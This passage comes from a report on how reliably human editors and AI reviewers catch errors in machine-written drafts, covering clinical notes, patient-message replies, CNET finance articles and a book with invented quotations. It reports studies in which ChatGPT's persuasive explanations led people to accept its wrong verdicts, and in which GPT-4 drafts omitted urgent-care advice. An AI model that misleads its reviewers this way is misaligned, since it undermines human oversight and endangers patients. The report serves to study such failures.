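| Krishna and colleagues | 4 selected checkers, 3 minutes per summary | Wrong statements | Found 62.2% of wrong words |
| MEDEC | 2 doctors | Wrong statements | Right about 81% and 69% of texts |
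| Bedi and colleagues | Clinicians with the source | Omissions | Found 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists | Missing words | Found 42% to 92%, average 61.8% |

The MEDEC figures aren't detection rates, because doctors also got credit for correctly marking a text as error-free. The tasks in the other rows differ too much for a ranking to mean much. Krishna and colleagues also chose their four checkers from 23 candidates for their skill at the task. Even so, none of the averages reaches two thirds, and a single editor would need to catch 97% of errors to make 95% of those 40-claim drafts error-free.

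It is unclear whether omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded speech, suggests that they are, because a reader has to recognise what is absent. Biro and colleagues found no such gap, but they had only four faulty drafts to compare. The difficulty also depends on the task. A doctor reading a reply about chest pain knows what advice it should contain, while someone checking a summary of an unfamiliar document has to read the document to find an omission.

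Human review can do much better with conspicuous errors. *For the record* cites a study of notes made by speech-recognition software in which review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such software often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, but a language model's errors usually do make sense, so an editor can't rely on noticing something odd. Editing also takes time. In simulations that the review article covers, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note that software had written in about a minute from a 15-minute consultation.

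### Doctors editing GPT-4's replies to patients

In an earlier simulation, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) examined how machine-written drafts change what doctors write. Six cancer doctors answered questions from 100 invented patients, first by writing their own replies and later by editing drafts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

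Reviewers judged that 58.3% of the machine-drafted replies to patients could be sent unedited and that 7.1% would put the patient at risk if sent unedited. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*, the danger usually came from drafts that didn't tell the patient to seek care urgently.

Chen and colleagues didn't plant errors in the drafts, so their study can't give a detection rate. The 7.1% includes only the risks that the doctors noticed. If they had noticed one risky draft in three, as Biro and colleagues' doctors did with faulty ones, the true share would have been about 21%. It is probably lower than 21%, because Chen and colleagues asked their doctors to judge each draft's safety, while Biro and colleagues' doctors were only preparing replies.

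The edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors had written unaided. Doctors may have kept a draft's extra explanation because it was useful to patients. But a draft also determines which topics the reply covers, and someone who edits it sentence by sentence may never consider what they would have written without it. Editors could write down the essential advice before opening the draft, which takes longer but gives them something to compare it with.

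### Links to the source and highlighted errors

Software that finds the evidence should help editors if looking things up takes most of their time. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built SymGen, a system for texts based on tables of data. Where the text should say that a player scored 30 points, the model writes a reference to the table cell that holds the score, and a program then fills in the number. A reader who hovers over the number sees where it came from. The references pointed to the right cell more than 99% of the time.

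In an experiment on whether the links help, 60 people recruited online each judged whether four basketball reports, two with links and two without, matched the table. With links, people took 20% less time on average, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier. But they were no better at telling whether a report contained an error.

According to Lijo's model of checking, people should miss fewer errors when evidence is quicker to find. In this experiment, the links saved people time but didn't help them catch more errors, even though they earned a bonus for right answers. The way the researchers planted the errors may partly explain this. They replaced one reference with another, so a wrong number could still link to a real table cell. The link then shows that the number is in the table, but the reader still has to notice that it counts, say, assists when the sentence is about rebounds.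 Links also don't help readers check words that have no reference, such as a claim that the team "dominated" the game.

Krishna and colleagues' tool, GenAudit, compares a text with its source, highlights words that the source doesn't support, suggests corrections and marks the source sentences that support the rest. In their experiment, four checkers had three minutes to review each of 96 news summaries, half with the tool and half without. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

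The gain is about what one would expect from a second, independent reviewer. On natural errors in summaries of similar news articles, GenAudit alone found 55% of the wrong words. If it did as well on the planted errors, and if the tool and the checkers missed errors independently, together they would find 83%. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because the tool found only 29% of the wrong words in GPT-3.5-Turbo's natural errors. With that rate, the same calculation gives 73%.

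Highlighting may also lead an editor to stop checking whatever the tool leaves unmarked. Across summaries by eight models, about 95% of the words GenAudit highlighted were wrong, but it missed about 60% of the wrong words. Krishna and colleagues could make it sensitive enough to find 60% of the wrong words instead of 40%, but then only 40% of the highlighted words were wrong, and an editor would spend much of the time dismissing false alarms.

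### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

A chatbot can also give its own verdict on a claim and explain it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Each saw 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to be as deceptive as possible. Each of five groups of 16 workers received a different kind of help. The explanations came from the version of ChatGPT available in mid-2023, which used ten Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

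Without help, people were right about 59% of the claims. Reading the passages raised this to 73% and took 2.53 minutes per claim. Reading ChatGPT's explanation raised it to 74% in only 1.01 minutes. On those figures the explanation looks like the better tool, but the average hides what happened when ChatGPT was wrong:

| Help provided | People right when ChatGPT was right | People right when ChatGPT was wrong |
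|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

The right-hand column matters most to an editor. It shows that people who saw the explanation caught only 35% of ChatGPT's errors, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they don't seem to have been suspicious. Each group made only about 70 judgements of this kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 49% to 35% was statistically significant.

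A more accurate model would make the explanation look even better. If the table's rates stayed the same, people with the explanation would be right more often overall than people with the passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would be right 84% of the time with the explanation and 78% with the passages. The employer would see faster work and fewer total mistakes. But the editor's job is to catch the model's errors, and the editor would catch 35% of them after reading the explanation, compared with 54% after reading the passages.

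People shown both the passages and ChatGPT's argument still caught only 43% of the model's errors. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone. An editor may do better by reading the source and forming a view before seeing the model's argument, though Si and colleagues didn't test that order.

When people saw only the explanation and correctly rejected it, their most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a judge's death and burial false and then listed facts that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would lose the clue they used most.

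Arguments for both sides raised the catch rate to 56% but made people less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, DeepSeek R1. Secondary-school graduates judged the model's answers to university entrance problems in maths and science that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

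People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and, by calculation from the published figures, rejected 47% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 75% but lowered rejection of wrong ones to 42%. With arguments on both sides, the figures were 68% and 53%. Each group of 25 people judged only about 100 wrong answers in total, so chance could account for the five- and six-point differences in rejection rates. The rise in acceptance is clearer. The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept answers, with little sign that it helped them spot errors.

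### AI reviewers on planted errors

By 2026 an editor could also ask another AI system to look for errors. Between March and June of that year, Litvak ran the ten altered psychology papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and through two commercial reviewing services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its reasoning setting on high, caught the most errors, 71 of the 100. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and the weakest service, Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

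Checking with GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents per paper, or about four cents for each error caught. The other service, Refine.ink, cost about $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, though it found the most errors that no other system caught. Running the same model three times uncovered no new errors, but adding a different system often did, much as adding a second editor does.

The systems still missed many of the same errors. All 11 configurations that Litvak ranked missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all 11 would miss a given error would be less than one in 5,000.

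GPT-5.5's 71 catches can't be compared with the doctors' one third, because no people reviewed Litvak's papers and the tasks have little in common. Litvak also didn't measure false positives, meaning complaints about things that aren't errors. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so an editor would have to read about 51 per paper to find the seven or so planted errors it caught in each. The other comments may include real flaws in the original papers as well as wrong complaints, and Litvak notes that models do raise illogical or invented objections. The number of catches is also somewhat uncertain, because a language model decided which comments matched a planted error and Litvak checked only a few cases by hand.

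The overall detection rate is probably not specific to psychology. Litvak reports that a University of Chicago research group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and that its best system found 71.6% of them.

### Why omissions escape AI judges

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistered plan. Without these, a careful reader should wonder whether the researchers had picked the results that suited them, but no system flagged this possibility.

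This weakness matters in clinical notes because omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three published audits of AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues examined it by testing LLM judges, which are language models that read a source and a text and flag problems. The main test set had 293 notes with a fact removed, 202 with a statement added or altered, and 112 clean notes.

The simplest judge, which was asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, flagged 84% of the notes with an added or altered statement. It flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the clean ones, so its flags were almost useless for finding omissions, which the question hadn't mentioned. When Fox and colleagues also asked whether anything important was missing, the judge flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the clean ones, so the added question increased flags on both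 kinds of note but hardly helped the judge tell them apart.

The likely reason is that a wrong statement gives the judge something to look up and an omission doesn't. If a note gives the wrong dose, the judge can check it against the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy, nothing in it directs the judge to where the patient mentioned one. Fu and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness in an easier test called AbsenceBench, in which models are given both the original and the edited document. The models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average for deletions. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words it has read, because a gap contains no words to weigh.

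Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question helped little and giving the judge a list of things to look for helped more, as expected if that explanation is right. They tried different instructions, scores instead of yes-or-no answers, eight votes instead of one, and software that searches for better prompts within the same computing budget. None produced a usable detector. Then they had a model list the facts in the transcript and check whether each one appeared in the note. Checking each fact separately found 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of clean notes. Doing everything in a single long answer found 36.9% of the omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes.

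These rates are much better than chance but no better than those of Biro and colleagues' doctors. In a smaller test, the version with separate checks flagged only three of 20 notes with an added or altered statement, because an invented fact isn't on the list of facts from the transcript. Editors who rely on AI judges therefore need one check for statements the source doesn't support and another for facts the text leaves out.

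The results depend partly on the model and its settings. To keep costs down, most of the judges had to answer without reasoning first. A judge based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't switch its reasoning off completely, found about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2% of clean notes, but it flagged 91% of the notes with added or altered statements. More reasoning is unlikely to close this gap entirely, since Litvak's systems included models on high reasoning settings and they missed the same seven omissions.

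Fox and colleagues also ran three of their judges on 261 notes from commercial products, which allows a rare comparison of planted and natural errors. The best ordinary judge found 8.3% of the planted omissions and 29.9% of the natural ones. The method with separate checks found 24.6% and 51.7%. False alarms also rose, from 6.5% to 9.8% for the ordinary judge and from 2.7% to 22.4% for the separate checks. Natural omissions may be easier to find, perhaps because some notes contain several. But language models had identified the natural omissions, so the count probably left out any that models tend to overlook. Some of the false alarms may therefore have been real omissions.

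Every practical method missed one kind of omission, in which a fact is left out of the section where it belongs but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a doctor finds that a patient has a tender abdomen, but the note mentions this only in passing in the diagnosis and not in the examination section. A later doctor who reads only the examination section will think the abdomen was normal. A judge that looks for the fact anywhere in the note will find it and won't flag the omission. In a test on 33 such notes, the version with separate checks flagged none. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people catch this kind of omission.

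## Records from drafting systems in daily use

Planted-error studies measure what reviewers catch in tasks set by researchers. Organisations that use machine-written drafts can also draw on records from everyday work, because their software can store each draft, the text someone finally sent and the time of each click. These records show how editors behave, but not what share of errors they catch.

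### Forecasters editing SumTime's drafts

An early detailed record comes from SumTime-Mousam, a program that used rules rather than a language model to write marine weather forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In 2003 the forecasting company Weathernews (UK) used it to draft 150 forecasts a day. A forecaster corrected the numerical weather data, had the program draft a forecast from them, and edited the text before sending it to the client. The program's developers, at the University of Aberdeen, compared drafts with final texts for 2,728 forecasts from June to August 2003, about a million words in all.

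The developers split the forecasts into 73,041 phrases, each describing the weather at one point in time. Forecasters left 60% of the phrases exactly as they were and changed 30%. The developers couldn't match the other 10% to anything in the final text, usually because the forecaster had chosen to report different changes in the weather. In the changed phrases, 65% of the edits added or deleted words, 20% replaced figures or wind directions, and 15% swapped one word for another.

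Many of the forecasters' edits were matters of taste, though the developers had assumed that forecasters would edit only mistakes. Three forecasters usually changed "easing" to "decreasing", while the rest usually left it alone. Other edits were needed only because of an earlier edit, such as removing "then" from a phrase after deleting the phrase before it. One forecaster edited 4% of phrases and another, among the most experienced, edited 93%. An edit is therefore weak evidence of an error. The record also omits some real corrections, because forecasters who spotted a problem in the weather data could fix it before the program wrote the final draft.

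Nobody timed the forecasters, but the developers estimated their editing effort by counting five units for each word added or replaced and one for each word deleted. On that scale, editing took 15% of the effort of writing the whole forecast by hand, not counting the time spent reading the forecast.

### How a hospital record system drafts a reply

Most of the newer records come from hospitals whose patients can write to their doctors online. Epic Systems, an American patient-records software company, announced a pilot of machine-drafted replies in April 2023. Many US health systems have since adopted them widely, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement by the American Society of Nephrology.

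Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, describe how the first version worked at Stanford:

1. A patient sends a message, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) sorts it into one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork.
2. The software combines the message with an instruction written for that category, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit.
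3. A stronger model, GPT-4, drafts a reply.
4. The clinician opens the message, sees the draft with it, and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".
5. The clinician edits or writes the reply and sends it.

The University of California San Diego tested the same system, and the draft usually arrived within a minute. Replies that began from a draft included a line telling the patient that a named doctor had reviewed and edited the automatic text. The software inserted this line by default, so it isn't evidence of how carefully the doctor read the draft.

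### The first hospital pilots

The San Diego pilot, described in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), is the only randomised one among these records. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 doctors in the same departments received no drafts. The researchers examined 10,679 replies, using the software's logs to separate reading time (from opening the message to starting a reply) from reply time (from starting the reply to sending it).

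Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance. Before the pilot, doctors in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying, so the changes amount to about six more seconds reading and four fewer replying per message.

Some doctors kept little of the draft beyond the pleasantries. One patient wrote that their knee had recovered but their elbow still hurt. The 103-word draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. In a 59-word final reply, the doctor kept the sentence about the knee, explained that x-rays were unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

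Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in July and August 2023 and compared them with their own earlier records. On average, each clinician used the machine-written draft for 20% of the replies that had one. Heavy users with few messages raise that average, and across all replies with a draft, clinicians used about one in seven. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% of drafts, while doctors and other prescribing clinicians used 15%.

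The logs showed no significant change in time, but clinicians used too few drafts to make one likely. Stanford's clinicians used drafts for roughly 15% of their replies, so even if each draft had halved the writing time, the average would have fallen by only about 11 seconds. Clinicians' averages varied so much between the two periods that a change of that size would be hard to tell from chance.

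Yet clinicians reported that the work felt easier. Among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. Editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. But the pilot had no comparison group, and people trying a new tool who know researchers are watching may rate it higher than they would a year later.

### How much of the draft clinicians keep

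*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) compared drafts with sent replies at a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians answered 919 messages between March and June 2024. The clinicians clicked "Start with Draft" 58% of the time, almost three times Stanford's rate. But in more than half of those cases they discarded nearly all of the draft, leaving less than a 10% word match with the sent reply. They made real use of a draft in about a quarter of all replies.

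Departments differed in how often their doctors started with the draft, even though everyone had the same prompts. Orthopaedic doctors did so every time and oncologists 21% of the time. The table shows median times, so the columns don't add up.

| How the reply began | Before writing | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Draft, at least 10% match | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
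| Draft, mostly discarded | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

A useful draft cut writing time by 14 seconds but added 19 seconds before writing began. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found no significant difference in total time between useful drafts and replies started from blank.

A larger log study in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025), followed 75 health workers from October 2023 to August 2024. The workers used 19.4% of drafts, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. However, staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages, which would explain some or all of the 24-second difference.

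The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. If the 19.4% covers only messages that got a reply, as it probably does, about one draft in 25 served any purpose. Staff may still have spent time looking at the others.

Two reviews suggest that these hospitals are typical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one pilot in which clinicians used 12% of drafts and another in which they used 17.5% but sent only 2.6% of all drafts with few or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 35 studies of machine-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, use was low, clinicians edited nearly everything they used, and savings in measured time were inconsistent.

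### What the Dartmouth study compared

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, set out to estimate editing work without asking clinicians to edit. From the records of a rural US hospital system they assembled 146,000 pairs of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, written between January 2020 and September 2024. Press coverage gives that figure prominence, but 144,000 of the pairs served to train models. The researchers scored drafts for only 700 messages, in three sets:

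- 300 real messages with new replies from four nurses, whom the researchers paid and asked what they would write if they had unlimited time
- 100 partly synthetic messages, which clinicians answered in the same way
- 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had actually sent.

The researchers generated the drafts for the study because the hospital system didn't allow them to use their models on incoming patient messages. They then compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. Dartmouth's own account, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the research as a study of "an online patient portal that uses AI", which wrongly suggests that doctors were already editing these drafts at work.

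### How edit-F1 counts additions and deletions

The study's main measure, edit-F1, estimates how much a clinician would have to change a draft to arrive at their own reply. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a language model trained for the purpose looks for a passage in the draft that the clinician wouldn't need to rewrite. If there is one, the sentence is a match (M). If there isn't, the clinician would have to add it (A). Any sentences left in the draft after all the matches are ones the clinician would delete (D). Then

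edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and two match. The clinician would add two sentences and delete eight, so the score is 4/14, or 0.29. A perfect draft would score 1.

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the share of editing that the draft saves, here 29%. This is correct only in comparison with deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply, which would take ten deletions and four additions. Clinicians don't have to do that, because they can click "Start Blank Reply" and write four sentences without deleting anything, whereas editing the draft takes ten changes.

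Whether a draft saves work compared with a blank page therefore depends on how much effort deleting takes. If deleting a sentence took as much effort as writing one, more than half of the draft's sentences would have to match. If it took a fifth as much, as SumTime's developers assumed for words, just over one in six (about 17%) would be enough. In the Dartmouth tests, 6% to 12% of the content matched in drafts from small models that the researchers had not adapted, and 20% matched in drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this rough calculation, the small models' drafts would usually add work and Gemini's would save a little, before counting reading time.

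### Low scores and disagreement between clinicians

The table gives the average edit-F1 scores. The three small models (Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B and Qwen3-8B) could run on a hospital's own computers. Fine-tuning means further training, here on the 144,000 past conversations.

| Source of the draft | Ideal replies, real messages | Ideal replies, partly synthetic messages | Replies actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|
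| Small models, not adapted | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Small models, fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Small models with TADPOLE | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with themes | not tested | 0.26 | not tested |
| Another clinician's reply | not tested | 0.24 | not tested |

The last row shows that a low score is weak evidence about quality. A doctor and two nurses each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers scored each person's replies as if they were drafts for the others. The average was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's score. If a competent colleague's reply would need that much rewriting, most of the predicted edits must reflect different habits and judgements, like the forecasters' choice between "easing" and "decreasing".

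Clinicians also disagree when they judge text they didn't write. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care doctors rated replies written by people and by GPT-4. Agreement between doctors on whether the same reply was usable was 0.012, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). A newer model may write better replies, but no single draft can match every clinician's preferences.

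Another reason Edit-F1 probably overstates real editing is that it compares the draft with what a clinician wrote without seeing the draft. Clinicians who see a draft may accept sentences they wouldn't have thought of, as the cancer doctors in Chen and colleagues' study seem to have done when they edited GPT-4's drafts.

Seegmiller and colleagues also compared replies across eight themes, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and plans in case the patient gets worse. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies and 2% of those from unadapted small models. In one case that Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux reported constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

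But the 36% is an average over the three sets, and the ideal replies account for nearly all of it. Only 5% of the replies that clinicians had sent contained a question about symptoms. Busy clinicians may ask by telephone or leave the question out. Either way, the models compare much worse with what clinicians would like to write than with what they usually send.

### TADPOLE, where clinicians' standards become training data

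A hospital that wants better drafts could fine-tune a model on the replies in its records, as the researchers did with the small models. But the model also learns to omit what busy clinicians leave out. Only 3% of the replies sent and 2% of the fine-tuned models' drafts included a backup plan, compared with about a third of the ideal replies clinicians wrote.

Seegmiller and colleagues designed TADPOLE (Thematic Agentic Direct Preference Optimization for Learning Enhancement) to train models on a higher standard. The eight themes came from real replies and from discussions with 13 doctors and nurses about what a good reply should contain. The method then has four steps:

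1. Fine-tune a small model on past conversations.
2. Have it write replies to 8,000 patient messages from the training data.
3. Have a larger model make two new versions of each reply, one with more content on a chosen theme and one with that content removed.
4. Train the small model on pairs of versions, so that it becomes more likely to write the fuller reply and less likely to write the poorer one.

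TADPOLE connects editing drafts with preparing training data by turning the standard an editor would apply to a draft into thousands of training examples. It worked for the themes, raising the share of drafts with a question about symptoms from 2% in the unadapted models to 29%.

The effect on predicted editing was much smaller. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TADPOLE raised the average score from 0.18 to 0.20 on the partly synthetic messages, made no difference on the ideal replies to real messages, and lowered it from 0.15 to 0.14 on replies actually sent. One would expect this pattern if TADPOLE teaches models to include things that clinicians value but seldom send. The 33% improvement in "accuracy" that Dartmouth reports is a relative gain in edit-F1 over unadapted models, and ordinary fine-tuning achieved much of it. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May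 Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) credits TADPOLE with a 26% reduction in editing, but that figure matches the score of Gemini, which the researchers didn't train. The best single TADPOLE model scored 0.25.

TADPOLE is also only partly dataset curation. Clinicians supplied the standard, but a language model rewrote the examples, and nobody compared all 8,000 sets with the patients' records. The training rewards a reply for covering a theme, even if what it adds is false. A hospital could ask clinicians to check a sample of the pairs before training.

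### Whether editing takes longer than writing

The study did not measure how long anyone took to edit a draft, and no clinician rewrote one in it. Dartmouth still claims in its account of the study that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing the replies themselves, though it lists actual editing time as a subject for future work. Other outlets repeated the claim, and JUCM went further with the headline *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages*. Patient Care Online pointed out that editing time had not been measured.

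The claim rests partly on the experience of Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers. Burdick reports that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but thinks that changing three quarters of a draft may take longer than starting over. Burdick guesses that drafts help substantially when doctors edit less than 30% of them.

The Dutch times loosely fit this idea. Replies took 171 seconds when clinicians discarded most of the draft, 153 when they kept more of it, and 157 when they started from a blank page. These differences are small, and clinicians may have discarded drafts more often when the question was hard. In the San Diego study, which randomized who received drafts first, the estimated time lost and time saved almost cancelled out. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a bad draft can waste time, but it doesn't show that drafting systems slow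 doctors down overall.

Drafts of clinical notes save time more reliably. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted the time clinicians spent editing. Sixteen found a notable saving, and the exception was a study of replies to patients. The published results were lopsided in a way that suggests small studies with disappointing results may be missing. In a small test of orthopaedic notes, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* found that doctors took 55 seconds to edit a draft and 81 to write a note from scratch. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted software that drafts notes from recorded consultations spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

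This is likely because writing a note is mostly typing, as the doctor was at the consultation and already knows what the note should contain. Replies written without a draft in the Dutch hospital had a median length of only 34 words, so most of the work was probably deciding what to advise, which a draft doesn't remove.

### Errors that leave no trace in the logs

Logs can show how often clinicians start with a draft, how much they change and how long they take, but not which errors they missed. A false sentence that a clinician overlooked looks the same in the log as a true one that the clinician checked and kept.

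The records also don't show how many errors clinicians corrected. One Dutch draft suggested waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four, but the records don't show whether three weeks was wrong or merely less cautious. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a false statement. Clinicians who caught every one would correct 5% of drafts, while clinicians who caught a third, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, would correct fewer than 2%. Since clinicians edit nearly every draft they use anyway, the two groups' logs would look almost the same.

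Time spent is an equally poor measure of checking. The Dutch drafts had a median length of about 50 words, which take 12 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. Clinicians who used them spent 19 seconds longer before they began to write, which left about seven seconds to judge the text, though they may have checked more while editing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also excluded the longest 4% of reading times and of writing times as probable interruptions, but some of those clinicians may have been looking something up.

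Garcia and colleagues report no adverse safety signals from the Stanford pilot. That is reassuring about obvious disasters, but they measured use, time and clinicians' opinions, which would not reveal a wrong dose that both doctor and patient accepted. One San Diego doctor who liked the drafts still worried about "inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

To find such errors, a hospital would have to take a random sample of sent replies and have a second clinician compare them with the patients' records. It could reduce the work by using the logs to mark sentences kept unchanged from the draft, where any machine-written errors the first clinician missed are most likely to be.

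## Published errors that passed human review

An error that a clinician misses in a reply to one patient may never be noticed. Errors in published text are more likely to be found, because the readers include experts, competitors and the people the text describes or quotes. Such readers have found errors in texts that editors or lawyers had already reviewed, and their complaints have sometimes forced a publisher to explain how the review worked.

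### CNET's explainers on personal finance

In November 2022, the technology news site CNET began using its own program to draft personal finance articles. By January 2023 it had published 77 of them, about 1% of its output over that period. In CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo describes a seed-text workflow in which editors wrote an outline, the program drafted the article, and the editors then expanded and corrected the draft. Guglielmo had also assured readers that an editor with expertise in the topic had fact-checked every article.

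One of the articles explained compound interest. It gave a version of the usual formula, in which a balance P, earning an annual rate r compounded n times a year, grows in t years to

P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

The article told readers that $10,000 deposited at 3%, compounded once a year, would earn them $10,300 after one year. But $10,300 is the whole balance, including the original $10,000. The saver earns $300, so the article overstated the earnings by a factor of 34. An editor who redid the arithmetic would also have arrived at $10,300 and might have missed the mistake, which was in the word "earn".

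The article also gave the interest on a $25,000 car loan at 4% as a flat $1,000 a year. On an ordinary car loan, each payment reduces the balance, and the borrower owes interest only on what remains. The flat figure would be right if the borrower repaid nothing until the end. With monthly payments over five years, the interest comes to about $916 in the first year, $118 in the last and $2,625 in total, compared with $5,000 at the flat rate. A third error was the claim that one-year certificates of deposit, savings products that lock money away for a fixed time, compound only once. Some banks compound them daily or monthly.

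Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) exposed all three errors, and a finance professor confirmed the first two. Guglielmo had just cited the CNET article containing them while defending the project, so CNET had good reason to make sure it was right. CNET's staff then found more problems, and Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* counted five errors in the published correction.

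CNET then audited all 77 articles. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) reports that reporters at The Verge found corrections on 41 of them, or 53%. Guglielmo described a small number of the corrections as substantial and others as minor, such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague wording. Some replaced phrases that were too close to other publishers' text. According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, CNET said that either an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed the copying. The share of articles with a serious factual error was therefore below 53%, but Guglielmo gave no count for each kind of correction, so nobody outside CNET can tell how far below. CNET also decided which errors counted as minor, and a transposed number in a finance article could cost a reader money.

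The editors could have left about 98% of claims free of errors and still published mostly articles that needed a correction. If each explainer made 40 claims and 1.9% of them still contained an error after editing, the residual-error formula gives a 53% chance that an article needs correcting.

Futurism suggested that CNET's editors had stopped paying close attention, like safety drivers in self-driving cars who lose focus when they have little to do. Automation bias is a reasonable guess, but the same errors could have been published if the editors had been short of time or hadn't known how lenders calculate interest.

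### Quotations in *The Future of Truth*

In May 2026 the American author and filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of one quotation. The newspaper's investigation, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, found more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) acknowledged that the total had reached 26 by October.

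The book had passed through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Dividing the 26 errors by the book's more than 400 citations wouldn't give a meaningful error rate, because a citation isn't the same thing as a quotation.

The quotations that the New York Times examined were wrong in different ways:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never made the statement about language models that the book attributed to her.
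- Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that two passages supposedly from one of her books weren't in it and contradicted her views.
- Meredith Broussard, who studies AI and journalism, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview rather than in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first part of a quotation as his own but not the wording of the second part.

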